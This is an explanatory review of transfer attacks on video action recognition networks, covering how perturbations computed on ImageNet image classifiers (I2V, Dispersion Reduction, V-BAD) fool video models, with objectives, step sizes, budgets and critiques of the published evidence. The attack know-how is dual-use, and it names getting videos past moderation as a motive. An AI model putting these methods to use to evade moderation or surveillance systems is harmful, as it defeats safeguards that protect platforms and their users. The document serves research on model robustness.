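# Attacking action recognition models with perturbations made on image classifiers

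## Action recognition models and transfer attacks

Action recognition is the task of giving a short video one label from a fixed list of actions. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017) introduced a standard collection of labelled videos covering 400 actions, including abseiling, air drumming and answering questions. Neural networks do this task well enough to be useful in content moderation, surveillance and sports analysis. But, as with networks that classify photographs, an attacker can make them return the wrong action by making small, computed changes to pixel values that a person watching the video barely notices, if at all. Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) list some likely motives in *VCR-Bench*, including getting a video past a moderation system.

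The most direct way to compute a perturbation requires the target network's weights. An attacker who lacks them can compute it on another network and hope that it also works on the target. The other network can even be an image classifier that has never processed a video.

### How a network reads a video

A ten-second video at 25 frames per second has 250 frames, but most networks take a smaller, fixed number at once, called a clip. The I2V (Image To Video) attack in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) perturbs each frame separately on an image classifier. Its target models took 32 frames, which for Kinetics were every second frame of a random stretch of 64. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Using Dynamic Cues* (Naseer, Mahmood and colleagues, 2023) drew 8 frames at random from each video. The attacker may not know which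 frames the target will take. At test time, a system may also average its scores over several clips or several crops of one clip.

The simplest video model applies an image network to each frame and combines the results with another module. If that module takes an average, the model ignores the order of the frames and so cannot distinguish opening a door from closing it, as Carreira and Zisserman (2017) note in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*. A recurrent layer such as an LSTM (long short-term memory) can in principle make the distinction, because it processes the frames in sequence and carries a state forward.

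A 3D-convolutional network combines information across frames much earlier. An ordinary convolution slides a small square filter over an image, while a 3D convolution slides a small block over height, width and time, so each output already depends on several neighbouring frames. Carreira and Zisserman built their model I3D by "inflating" an image network. They repeated the weights of each N × N filter N times along the time axis and divided them by N. On a video that repeats a single frame, the inflated network responds exactly as the image network does to that frame. Training on real video then starts from these weights.

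Researchers have repeatedly attacked several later designs. The Non-local network (NL) extends I3D with an operation that relates positions far apart in time. SlowFast has two pathways. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (2018) describes a fast pathway that takes several times as many frames as the slow one but has only a fraction of its channels, so it needs little computation but is weaker on spatial detail. The Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN) combines features (the numbers a network computes in its inner layers) from several depths to recognise actions that run at different speeds. Wei and colleagues attacked 50-layer and 101-layer versions of NL, SlowFast and TPN. On clean videos, these six models scored between 75 and 80 per cent on Kinetics-400 and between 81 and 90 per cent on UCF-101, an older and smaller dataset.

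*Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, a video transformer that uses attention instead of convolution. It cuts each frame into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and attention updates each patch with a weighted mix of other patches. Attention over every patch of every frame takes a lot of computation. Eight frames of 224 × 224 pixels make 1,568 patches, and each patch needs 1,569 comparisons (the extra one is with a token that collects information for the final label). TimeSformer's "divided space-time attention" reduces this to 206 comparisons per patch. Within each block, a patch first attends to the patches at the same location in the other frames, then to the patches in its own frame.

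### Which datasets need motion

How much this temporal modeling matters depends on the dataset. UCF-101, introduced in *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012), contains user-uploaded videos of 101 actions. HMDB-51 draws on films as well as the web, and Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues (2011) argue in *HMDB* that its 51 classes differ mainly in motion and less in pose. Kinetics-400 has clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video.

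To build the Something-Something dataset, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, gave crowdworkers templates such as "dropping something into something" and had them film the action with objects they chose, so that the object provides little information about the label. The attack experiments use the second version, which contains 220,847 videos according to *Context-Aware Network Based on Multi-scale Spatio-temporal Attention for Action Recognition in Videos* (2025).

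The table lists both models that process frames separately and models that relate frames to each other. The I3D rows come from Carreira and Zisserman, and the TimeSformer rows come from Bertasius and colleagues.

| Dataset | Classes | Videos | Frames separate (% correct) | Frames related (% correct) | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 101 | 13,320 | 83.6 | 84.5 | frame average; I3D |
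| HMDB-51 | 51 | 6,766 | 43.2 | 49.8 | frame average; I3D |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | about 240,000 | 62.2 | 71.1 | frame average; I3D |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | about 240,000 | 76.9 | 78.0 | TimeSformer, space-only; divided |
| Something-Something v2 | 174 | 220,847 | 36.6 | 59.5 | TimeSformer, space-only; divided |

Averaging over single frames lowers accuracy by less than one point on UCF-101, but by 23 points on Something-Something v2. Model capacity does not explain the larger loss, because a TimeSformer with joint attention over space and time reached 58.5 with exactly as many parameters as the space-only version. On Kinetics-400, the loss is nine points with I3D and only one with TimeSformer, probably because TimeSformer starts from a stronger image network, pretrained on more photographs. Either model can classify most Kinetics videos correctly from still frames.

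HMDB-51 falls somewhere between the two. Kuehne and colleagues tested ten of its classes and reached 35 per cent accuracy from hand-marked joint positions in single frames, against 54 per cent from motion features of the whole clip. Joint positions leave out the scenery, which a network can also use, so this test underestimates how much single frames reveal about the action.

Even in Something-Something, fewer classes depend on strict frame order than the dataset's reputation suggests. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) showed people videos as slide shows of shuffled frames, without apparent motion, and identified the classes in which recognition fell sharply. These were 32 of the 400 classes in Kinetics, using a cut-off of a 40-point drop, and 18 of the 174 in the first version of Something-Something, using a stricter cut-off of 60 points. People can often reconstruct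 the order of shuffled frames. In an example from Wijayasingha's *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (2026), somebody bends a match until it breaks, and two frames, one with the match whole and one with it broken, are enough for the network's answer. Such a class requires a comparison between frames. Other pairs of classes do depend on direction, such as moving something from left to right and from right to left, an example in *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022).

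*A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022) reports that most of the video models examined favoured static information over dynamic, the same bias found in most of the data. This bias should help an attacker whose only tool works on still images. It also makes success on UCF-101 or Kinetics weaker evidence than success on Something-Something would be.

### Perturbations and what the attacker knows

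Write a clip as $x$, an array of frames, pixels and colour channels, with the true label $y$, and write the target model as $f$. An untargeted attack looks for an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{while} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The L-infinity norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in $\delta$, so the condition caps the change to each pixel value separately at $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Wei and colleagues and Naseer and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, about 6 per cent of the range. A clip of 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels contains about 4.8 million values, and the attacker may change each of them by up to that amount. The norm does not limit how the change in one frame relates to the change in the next. "Untargeted" means that any wrong label will do, which is an easier goal than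 forcing a particular label. The attacks are also digital, meaning that the attacker edits the file and does not alter the scene being filmed.

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how to change each pixel value to increase the error. In the query-based setting, the attacker can only submit videos and use the target's many answers to estimate which changes help. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes $\delta$ on a surrogate model and submits the finished video to the target, without needing the target's weights or repeated queries.

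Transfer attackers differ in what they have access to. Wei and colleagues assume the attacker has only image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Naseer and colleagues assume considerably more in their main experiments, where the attacker also has the target model's training videos.

The standard algorithms climb the gradient of a loss $J$, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the true label a low probability. With $g$ for the surrogate, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size:

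$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(g(x), y)\big).$$

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps of this kind and clips the result to the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same but usually starts from a random point within the budget. Iteration strengthens the attack on the surrogate but often weakens it on other models, because $\delta$ overfits to the surrogate. Momentum counters this by accumulating gradients over the steps, which limits the effect of any single gradient. Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the input during the search, so that $\delta$ has to work on many slightly different versions of the frame.

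Naseer and colleagues attacked a 3D-convolutional network using a small image transformer as the surrogate and a loss that needs no action label. One FGSM step cut the network's accuracy on UCF-101 from 79.9 to 25.7 per cent. Twenty iterations of PGD cut it only to 69.4, and twenty iterations with momentum cut it to 42.0. FGSM may have done better partly because it makes larger changes, moving nearly every pixel value by the full 16.

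Wei and colleagues describe two difficulties specific to image surrogates. First, an image model processes one frame at a time, so its gradients carry no information about motion, which a video model's features may depend on. Second, the labels do not match. An ImageNet classifier typically chooses among a thousand categories, mostly objects and animals, while a video's label might be "catching or throwing baseball". No output of the surrogate represents that action, so $J(g(x), y)$ is undefined and the attacker cannot apply the usual classification loss directly. Replacing $y$ with the surrogate's own prediction, and driving each frame away from "baseball" or "scoreboard", may fail because the target's decision may not depend on those objects and the surrogate's prediction may change from one frame to the next. Wei and colleagues instead perturb the frames to disrupt the surrogate's features,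 which requires no labels. Naseer and colleagues train additional parts on videos, including an output layer for actions.

### Two ways of counting

Attack success rate is the share of attacked videos that the target misclassifies. Adversarial accuracy, or robust accuracy, is the share that the target still classifies correctly, so the two add up to 100 per cent on the same set of videos. A stronger attack has a higher success rate and leaves the target with lower adversarial accuracy. Researchers choose their videos differently, though. Wei and colleagues drew one video per class and used only videos that all their models classify correctly when clean, so every error can be attributed to the attack. Naseer and colleagues drew 1,500 validation videos at random for most datasets, including videos that the target misclassifies even without an attack.

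Suppose that target A classifies 500 of 1,000 clean videos correctly, and 200 of them after the attack. Its adversarial accuracy is 20 per cent. Subtracting from 100 suggests a success rate of 80 per cent, but 500 of the 800 errors were there before anybody touched a pixel. Of the 500 videos that the attack could spoil it spoiled 300, which is a success rate of 60 per cent. Now let target B classify 900 correctly before the attack and 300 after it. B has an adversarial accuracy of 30 per cent and a success rate against it of 67 per cent. Going by adversarial accuracy, B is the more robust model. Going by success rate, A is. If no video that was wrong at first turns right under attack, the conversion is

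$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}),$$

with the success rate taken over the videos that the target got right when clean.

The reversal happens in practice. Plinskiy and colleagues report both metrics, averaged over several targeted attacks. TPN's accuracy fell from 63.1 per cent on clean videos to 25.5 per cent under attack, and UniFormerV2's fell from 86.7 to 27.0. UniFormerV2's 1.5-point lead under attack means little on a test set of 100 videos, but accuracy under attack alone does not show that the attacks succeeded more often against UniFormerV2, in 68.9 per cent of cases compared with 59.6 for TPN.

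Selecting only videos that every model classifies correctly removes this confusion but shrinks the sample. It left Wei and colleagues with 101 videos from UCF-101, so each video counts for about one percentage point, and a success rate of 70 per cent has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. When videos are chosen at random, the confusion is greatest for targets that already perform poorly on clean videos. The 3D-convolutional target of Naseer and colleagues classified only 26.7 per cent of clean Something-Something v2 videos correctly. One FGSM attack lowered this to 14.7 per cent, but by the conversion above, it fooled the model on only about 45 per cent of the videos it had classified correctly.

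## What image and video networks have in common

A perturbation computed on an image classifier should fool a video network if the two networks respond to the same patterns in the pixels. They plausibly do, since both learn from natural scenes. But the attack could also work because the video network is so fragile that almost any strong pattern disturbs it, in which case the image model contributes little.

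### Image models as a guide for queries

Early evidence comes from Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*. Their attack, V-BAD, combines image models with queries to the target, which returns only its top label and that label's probability. Estimating a gradient for millions of pixel values this way takes a very large number of queries, so V-BAD reduces the number of values it has to estimate. At each step, it feeds the frames to three ImageNet classifiers and computes the pixel changes that would move each frame's features towards those of random noise (or, in a targeted attack, towards those of a video of the desired class). It keeps only the sign of each change. It then divides every frame into 64 square patches and uses queries to estimate one weight per patch, or 2,048 weights for a 32-frame clip.

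Write $u^{(m)}$ for the proposed pattern on patch $m$, scaled to unit length and zero everywhere else, and $g$ for the target's true gradient. With perfectly estimated weights, the direction of the step comes from

$$\hat g = \sum_m \big(u^{(m)} \cdot g\big)\, u^{(m)},$$

the projection of $g$ onto the space that the patterns span. The image models thus determine the patterns, while the queries determine how strongly to apply each one and whether to reverse it.

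Jiang and colleagues tested several starting patterns on 20 classes of UCF-101, apparently with one video per class. Random signs needed 107,499 queries on average and succeeded on 95 per cent of the videos. Patterns from a single image model, ResNet-50, needed 57,361 and always succeeded, and patterns from three image models together needed 49,797. A constant pattern, which brightens or darkens each patch and requires no image model, saved about as many queries, needing 51,786. However, it succeeded on only 70 per cent of the videos, and leaving out the failed attacks makes its average misleadingly low. The image models' clearest advantage over the constant pattern is their higher success rate.

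Jiang and colleagues also compared the starting patterns with the target's true gradient on 50 videos, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The image models' patterns scored −0.00027. In a clip of 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels, random signs typically score about ±0.0005, so the patterns as a whole were no better aligned with the gradient than random signs would be. Jiang and colleagues suggest there may be "a huge gap" between the image model and the video model. After the queries had set the patch weights, the cosine rose to 0.0047, compared with 0.0035 and 0.0030 for two variants without image models.

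The two findings are compatible. Some patches may point along the gradient and others against it, so that they cancel out over the whole clip. An attacker can then use queries to find and reverse the wrong ones, which is impossible in a transfer attack without queries. However, the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and a perturbation of 16 out of 255 may disturb a network in a direction where a tiny step has no effect.

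### Features compared on 400 videos

Wei and colleagues took the reduction in queries as a hint that image and video models have similar features, so they measured the similarity directly. They passed 400 random Kinetics-400 videos through four image models (AlexNet, ResNet-101, SqueezeNet and VGG-16) and through video models, averaged the features, and computed the cosine similarity between the averages. For each image model, they chose the layer that gave the highest similarity. The supplement reports similarities between 0.07 and 0.38 on clean videos for the second to fourth blocks of three video models. Adversarial versions of the videos changed none of these values by more than 0.07.

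These values are low, but they are hard to interpret because the order of channels in a trained network is arbitrary. Channel 37 in ResNet-101 need not correspond to channel 37 in SlowFast, so two networks could encode exactly the same information and still have a low cosine similarity. Measures such as centred kernel alignment avoid this problem by comparing how each network arranges the same inputs relative to one another.

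Zero is also the wrong baseline, because the layers in question generally end in an operation that sets negative values to zero, and two unrelated vectors without negative entries still have a positive cosine. If the activations were independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, with the negative half set to zero, the expected cosine would be $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. Real activations have other distributions, so 0.32 is not the exact baseline, but the calculation shows that a cosine of 0.3 need not indicate shared features. Wei and colleagues give no figure for unrelated or untrained networks.

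In their second analysis, they attacked the video model NL-101 with BIM and recorded the average activation of each of the 2,048 channels in its penultimate layer, before and after. They recorded the same averages for the image model ResNet-101 on the same videos. The activations shifted in both models. But this is transfer from video to image, the reverse of what the attacker needs, and a shift in activations need not change a prediction. According to the supplement by Wei and colleagues, BIM perturbations made on NL-101 fooled video models of other architectures on only 11 per cent of Kinetics videos. Random noise would presumably shift the activations somewhat too.

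The third analysis goes from image models to video models, as the attack does. Wei and colleagues ran their I2V attack for 60 steps. The attack lowers the similarity between an image model's features for the clean frame and its features for the attacked frame. At each step, they measured this similarity in both the image model and the video model. The correlation between the two curves was close to 1 for NL-101, and between 0.92 and 0.99 for SlowFast-101 and TPN-101.

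This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two curves that both fall over 60 steps will correlate highly almost whatever makes them fall. A straight line and an exponential decay that loses 95 per cent of its height correlate at 0.93. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the fall. If similarity dropped from 1 to 0.1 in the image model and only from 1 to 0.98 in the video model, the coefficient could still be exactly 1. The perturbation also starts at almost nothing and grows as the attack proceeds, which is an obvious common cause of both falls. Steadily increasing random noise would pull both curves down as well. The useful comparison would be how much further the attack moves the video model's features than noise of equal size does.

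Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, come closer to such a comparison. They computed universal perturbations, where the attacker adds the same perturbation to many videos, and measured the similarity between clean and attacked features inside the video models. Among the attacks without access to the target, the one made on ResNet-101 with ImageNet photographs lowered the similarity more than any other, including those made on other video models. Each pixel value could change by at most 16 out of 255, so a larger budget does not explain the difference. This is better evidence that something specific to image features matters. However, the attack's loss also makes neighbouring frames dissimilar, so the result does not isolate the effect of disturbing each frame's features.

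### Similarity between neighbouring frames

In *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos*, Wang, Guo and Wang (2023) avoid the problem of channel order by comparing frames within each network. They computed how similar the features of each frame are to those of the next, once in an image model and once in the video model TPN-101, and correlated the two sets of values over 400 random Kinetics-400 videos. They chose TPN-101 because it does not reduce the number of frames as it processes a clip, so its features still correspond to particular frames. The table lists their correlations beside those that Wei and colleagues measured during the attack.

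| Image model | During the attack, SlowFast-101 | During the attack, TPN-101 | Neighbouring frames, TPN-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.913 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.933 |
| VGG-16 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.941 |

The numbers in the last column come from clean videos, so the growth of a perturbation cannot explain them, but the content of the videos can. When a camera pans quickly or the scene cuts, neighbouring frames differ more in their raw pixels, and any network that responds to its input will produce features that differ more too. When nothing moves, every network gives neighbouring frames nearly the same features. A correlation computed on raw pixels would show how much of the 0.91 to 0.997 requires trained features, but Wang and colleagues do not report one. Because the videos were clean, the result is not direct evidence about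 perturbations. It also comes from a single video model, chosen for a property that makes it more like an image model than many other video models are.

The results are too irregular to show that image models with a higher correlation benefit more from a loss that separates neighbouring frames, as they should if the correlation reflects something an attacker can exploit. Wang and colleagues use this relationship to explain the results for SqueezeNet, where adding such a loss to I2V raised the success rate by only 0.5 points on UCF-101 and lowered it by 0.6 on Kinetics-400. ResNet-101, which has the highest correlation, gained 6.1 and 1.8 points, but AlexNet gained 3.7 and 1.0 despite having a lower correlation than SqueezeNet. The comparison also covers only four image models, and only 101 test videos from UCF-101.

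### Whether the targets inherited ImageNet weights

Some of the transfer could be due to how video networks are initialized. Many, like the original I3D, start training from the weights of an image network. If the target's filters are still similar to those of an ImageNet classifier, attacking the classifier is nearly the same as attacking the target. The result would then apply to video networks initialized from ImageNet classifiers, but perhaps not to others.

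| Study | Target models | Starting weights, as described |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | CNN+LSTM | ImageNet ResNet-101 as the frame network |
| Jiang and colleagues | I3D | Kinetics-400; what came before is not stated |
| Wei and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | NL, SlowFast, TPN | "from scratch" on Kinetics-400, then fine-tuned on UCF-101 |
| Kim and colleagues | NL, SlowFast, TPN for UCF-101 | the trained models of Wei and colleagues |
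| Kim and colleagues | NL, SlowFast, TPN for Kinetics-400 | downloaded from the gluon library; start not stated |
| Naseer and colleagues | TimeSformer, 3D ResNet | default settings of the TimeSformer code |

If "from scratch" means from random weights, the video models that Wei and colleagues attacked did not start from ImageNet-trained weights, and I2V still fooled them. Transfer would then not require inherited weights. Similar architecture might still matter, since all six targets use a 3D version of ResNet, and ResNet-101 was the most effective of the four image surrogates.

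"From scratch" is not always literal, though. Naseer and colleagues also describe their video models as trained from scratch, but they used the TimeSformer code with its default settings, and Bertasius and colleagues initialise TimeSformer's attention layers from an image transformer. They also start the I3D model they use for comparison from an ImageNet network. 90.6 per cent accuracy on a dataset as small as UCF-101 would be surprising for a transformer that began with random weights. Naseer and colleagues probably mean only that they trained the whole network on video.

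Jiang and colleagues provide the most suggestive comparison, because one of their targets certainly contains ImageNet weights. In untargeted attacks on UCF-101, V-BAD needed an average of 784 queries against the CNN+LSTM, while a variant with constant patterns needed 8,674, about 11 times as many. The difference was much smaller on I3D, where V-BAD needed 3,642 queries and the variant 5,143. Results were similar on HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400, where V-BAD reduced queries by a factor of three and a half to four on the CNN+LSTM and about one and a half on I3D. Jiang and colleagues attribute the better transfer to the similar 2D network inside the CNN+LSTM. That could refer to the weights or to the architecture, because this target also processes each frame separately before the recurrent layer combines them. Besides using constant patterns, the variant groups pixels at random, so the image models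 may not account for the whole reduction.

However, Naseer and colleagues found that a single FGSM step on their smallest image transformer lowered TimeSformer's accuracy on UCF-101 only from 90.6 to 75.1 per cent. By the conversion given earlier, the attack's success rate was about 17 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the 3D ResNet. TimeSformer was much harder to fool even though it has the better documented link to an image transformer. Being derived from one image network is evidently not enough to make a video network vulnerable to perturbations made on another.

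### What a causal test would involve

To test whether perturbations transfer because video networks inherit filters from image training, one could train the same video architecture twice on the same videos, starting once from ImageNet weights and once from random weights, until both networks reach similar accuracy. One would then attack both with identical perturbations. A much lower success rate against the second network would mean that inherited filters account for most of the transfer. A third network, started from ImageNet weights trained independently of the surrogate's, would help to show whether transfer depends on those particular filters or only on training with the same photographs.

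To test whether an attack works by changing features the two networks share, one could first use clean frames to find the directions in a video network's layer that vary together with the image model's features. One would then run an attacked clip through the video network and, in those directions only, restore the activations from the clean clip. If this brought back the correct label and an equally large change in random directions did not, the attack would depend on changing the shared features.

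None of these five studies reports either experiment. The closest is a test in which Wei and colleagues attacked different layers of the image model. Middle layers gave the highest success rates, and the layers they chose for the attack were the ones they had picked as the closest match with the video models. We would expect this if the attack works through features that image and video models share. But Wang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that attacks on the middle layers of one image classifier also transfer to other image classifiers, so the advantage of middle layers may have nothing to do with video.

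## Perturbing each frame separately

The I2V attack perturbs each frame of a video separately, as a still image, then puts the frames back in order. Huang, Jiang and colleagues later used a similar image-to-video approach in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* to attack multimodal language models that answer questions about videos.

### The attack on one frame

The attack first passes frame $x^i$ through the image classifier $g$ and records the activations of one middle layer $l$, written $g_l(x^i)$. With ResNet-101 and a frame of 224 × 224 pixels, the second of the network's four blocks produces 512 channels of 28 × 28 values, or about 400,000 numbers. The later layers of the classifier, including its output layer, play no part. The attack then looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that turns this long list of numbers in as different a direction as possible:

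$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{g_l(x^i+\delta)\cdot g_l(x^i)}{\|g_l(x^i+\delta)\|\;\|g_l(x^i)\|} \quad \text{while} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the features of the perturbed frame and those of the clean frame. Wei and colleagues minimise it with Adam, a standard optimiser that divides a running average of each value's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Every pixel value therefore moves by roughly the step size, whether its gradient is large or small. They take 60 steps of 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as their starting value suggests, each step is about 1.3 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. A value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit of 16 after 13 steps.

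The search cannot start from the clean frame itself. Write $a$ for the clean features and $b$ for the perturbed ones. The gradient of the cosine with respect to $b$ is

$$\nabla_b \cos(a,b) = \frac{1}{\|b\|}\left(\frac{a}{\|a\|} - \cos(a,b)\,\frac{b}{\|b\|}\right),$$

and when $b=a$ the bracket is zero. The similarity is then at its maximum, and the gradient gives no direction in which to leave it. Wei and colleagues therefore start with a perturbation of 0.01/255 at every pixel value, following an earlier attack on videos. This is a hundredth of one level, far too little to see, but generally enough to produce a usable gradient.

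After the last step, the attack cuts every change larger than 16 back to 16. The published algorithm does this only once, so Adam can exceed the budget during the search, and the cut may undo part of the search's progress. The procedure then starts again on the next frame. A 32-frame clip takes 1,920 forward and backward passes through the image model and none through the target.

The attack perturbs each frame independently, so shuffling the video first would produce the same perturbed frames in the shuffled order. Two identical frames would receive identical perturbations because the starting value is not random. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier cross-modal attacks for applying an image attack directly to a video in this way.

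### Why the attack needs no label

The cosine loss avoids the mismatch between ImageNet categories and actions because it uses the clean frame as the reference. The attacker does not need to know the true action, the target's list of actions, or the surrogate's prediction for the frame. However, the attacker cannot control which wrong label the target predicts.

Wei and colleagues use the simplest case, in which $l$ is the last layer before the output, to argue that turning the features should spoil a prediction. In this case, the classifier scores each class by the dot product of the features with that class's weights. If it classifies a frame correctly, the features are probably well aligned with the weights of the true class, so turning them away from those weights lowers that class's score.

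Suppose a layer has only three features, with values (3, 4, 0) for the clean frame, and the true class has weights (0.6, 0.8, 0). The true class's score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The attack changes the features to (1, 0, 5). The dot product of the old and new features is 3, and their lengths are 5 and about 5.1, so their cosine falls from 1 to about 0.12. The true class's score falls to 0.6, and the score of a second class with weights (0, 0, 1) rises from 0 to 5, so the prediction changes.

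The example works so well because the true class's weights point in exactly the same direction as the clean features. If the true class also gave weight to the third feature, with weights (0.6, 0.8, 1), its score would rise from 5 to 5.6 under the same attack, although the cosine between the clean and perturbed features would be just as low. The argument also depends on the features keeping their length. The features (10, 0, 50) have the same cosine with the clean features as (1, 0, 5), but would raise the true class's score in the original example from 5 to 6. The second class would still win, with a score of 50.

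The attack also works on a middle layer, with many layers between its features and any score, and the score that matters comes from another network. Wei and colleagues rely on the similarity between image and video features to link the middle layer to that score. The derivation therefore explains why the loss is a sensible choice, but only the measured success rates show that it works on a video model.

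The cosine cannot fall below 0 here, although in general it can reach −1, when two vectors point in opposite directions. The layers that Wei and colleagues considered all end in a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so no term in the dot product can be negative. The cosine is 0 only if no feature is active in both frames. In the example, (0, 0, 5) would give a cosine of 0, while (1, 0, 5) gives one slightly above 0 because the first feature is still active.

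Wei and colleagues describe the perturbed features as orthogonal to the clean ones, which is therefore the furthest the attack can go. Under the bell-curve assumption of the previous section, the features of two unrelated frames would have a cosine of about 0.32. A perturbation that brings the cosine below that level has made the frame less similar to its clean version than an unrelated frame would be, at least at this layer.

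### Dispersion Reduction

An earlier attack also disturbs a middle layer without using a label. In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) wanted perturbations made on an image classifier to work on systems with other tasks, such as finding objects or reading text. They reasoned that just as a photograph with very low contrast is hard to make out, a feature map with very little variation should be of little use to the layers that follow. Their attack, Dispersion Reduction (DR), minimises the standard deviation of all the values in one feature map. An earlier version of the work, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), states that the optimum is a map whose elements all have the same value.

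Lu and colleagues give a short argument for why this should lower the score of the true class. Let $a$ be the features and let $y_c = w_c \cdot a$ be the score of class $c$. A small step that reduces the standard deviation moves every feature towards the mean. Up to a constant factor, the score then changes by

$$\Delta y_c \propto -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_c, a)}{\operatorname{Std}(a)} .$$

If the class gives large weights to large features, which is likely for a class with a high score, the covariance is positive and the score falls. The same argument applies if $y_c$ is any other activation that signals the presence of something in the image, so Lu and colleagues expect the attack to work across tasks.

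However, the scores of other classes can also fall, and the prediction changes only if the true class's score falls below one of them. The three-feature example shows how much the two losses differ for the same change. The true class again has weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the rival has (0, 0, 1).

| Features | Cosine with clean features | Standard deviation | Score of true class | Score of rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
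| Clean: (3, 4, 0) | 1 | 2.08 | 5 | 0 |
| Turned: (1, 0, 5) | 0.12 | 2.65 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Halved: (1.5, 2, 0) | 1 | 1.04 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Flat: (2.33, 2.33, 2.33) | 0.81 | 0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Turning the features raises their standard deviation, so by DR's measure it is worse than no attack, yet it is the only change here that alters the prediction. Halving all the features lowers DR's loss considerably but does not change the order of the scores. Even perfectly flat features leave the true class ahead in this example, and their cosine with the clean features is still 0.81. Real feature maps have hundreds of thousands of values, many of them zero, so flattening one would remove far more information than it does here. But the weakness is general, because DR can always lower its loss by shrinking the features, which has no effect on I2V's loss unless their direction also changes.

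DR was nevertheless a strong attack on image systems. Lu and colleagues sent 100 perturbed photographs to Google Cloud Vision's labelling service, and counted an answer as correct if the top label matched the one for the clean photograph. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, DR left 23 per cent of the answers correct. An iterative attack with momentum on the classification loss left 41 per cent, and the same attack with input diversity left 39 per cent.

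Wei and colleagues applied DR to video frames in the same way as I2V, with the same four image models. The table gives the average success rate of each attack, calculated from the results for the six individual target models.

| Image surrogate | Kinetics-400, I2V (%) | Kinetics-400, DR (%) | UCF-101, I2V (%) | UCF-101, DR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.2 | 34.7 | 42.7 | 20.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 75.0 | 41.4 | 62.0 | 20.3 |
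| SqueezeNet | 54.3 | 28.2 | 38.6 | 14.2 |
| VGG-16 | 55.3 | 27.5 | 35.8 | 17.3 |
| All four together | 77.9 | – | 65.7 | – |

I2V beat DR for every combination of surrogate, target and dataset. The smallest of the 48 gaps was almost 15 percentage points, which would be hard to explain by the choice of videos, even with only 101 videos from UCF-101.

The settings may explain part of the gap. Wei and colleagues chose the step size and number of steps for I2V and used the same ones for DR, whereas Lu and colleagues had used 100 steps with a step size of 4/255, about three times as large. More steps made DR stronger against object detectors, but even with 20 steps it did better there than the rival attacks did with 500, so it does not seem to depend heavily on a long search. The 34-point gap with ResNet-101 on Kinetics-400 is also probably too large for the settings alone to explain.

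The DR figures also serve as a rough control, and the kind of pattern evidently makes a large difference. With SqueezeNet as the surrogate and a budget of 16 for both attacks, DR fooled TPN-101 on only 5 per cent of the UCF-101 videos, against 24 per cent for I2V. If any strong pattern could upset video networks, DR should have succeeded about as often as I2V. However, DR may leave more pixel values short of the limit, so a comparison with random noise at the full 16 would be cleaner.

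### Which layer to attack

Wei and colleagues found the higher success rates of middle layers by testing four layers in each image model. They used the outputs of the four blocks in ResNet-101 and the first, fifth, ninth and thirteenth ReLU layers in VGG-16.

Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they attacked different layers of VGG-16 with DR and tested the images on object detectors and segmentation networks, which label every pixel. The standard deviation fell most in the middle layers. They suggest that features in the first layers are still close to the pixels, so the limit on pixel changes also restricts how much those features can change. Near the output, the standard deviation is already small and cannot drop much further.

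This explanation carries over to I2V only for the first layers. Their features record little more than local edges and colours, so a change of 16 out of 255 cannot do much to their direction. The explanation fails for the last layers because a cosine always starts at 1, however small the features are. A more likely reason for those layers is that they specialise in telling ImageNet's thousand categories apart. A perturbation can then change the direction of their features by altering details that matter for dog breeds but not for a video of somebody playing basketball.

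The two groups arrived at the same depth. Lu and colleagues attacked the end of the second group of layers in ResNet-152, and Wei and colleagues used the corresponding block of ResNet-101 when they tested step sizes. An attacker can therefore probably find a suitable layer by testing on other image systems, without access to a video model.

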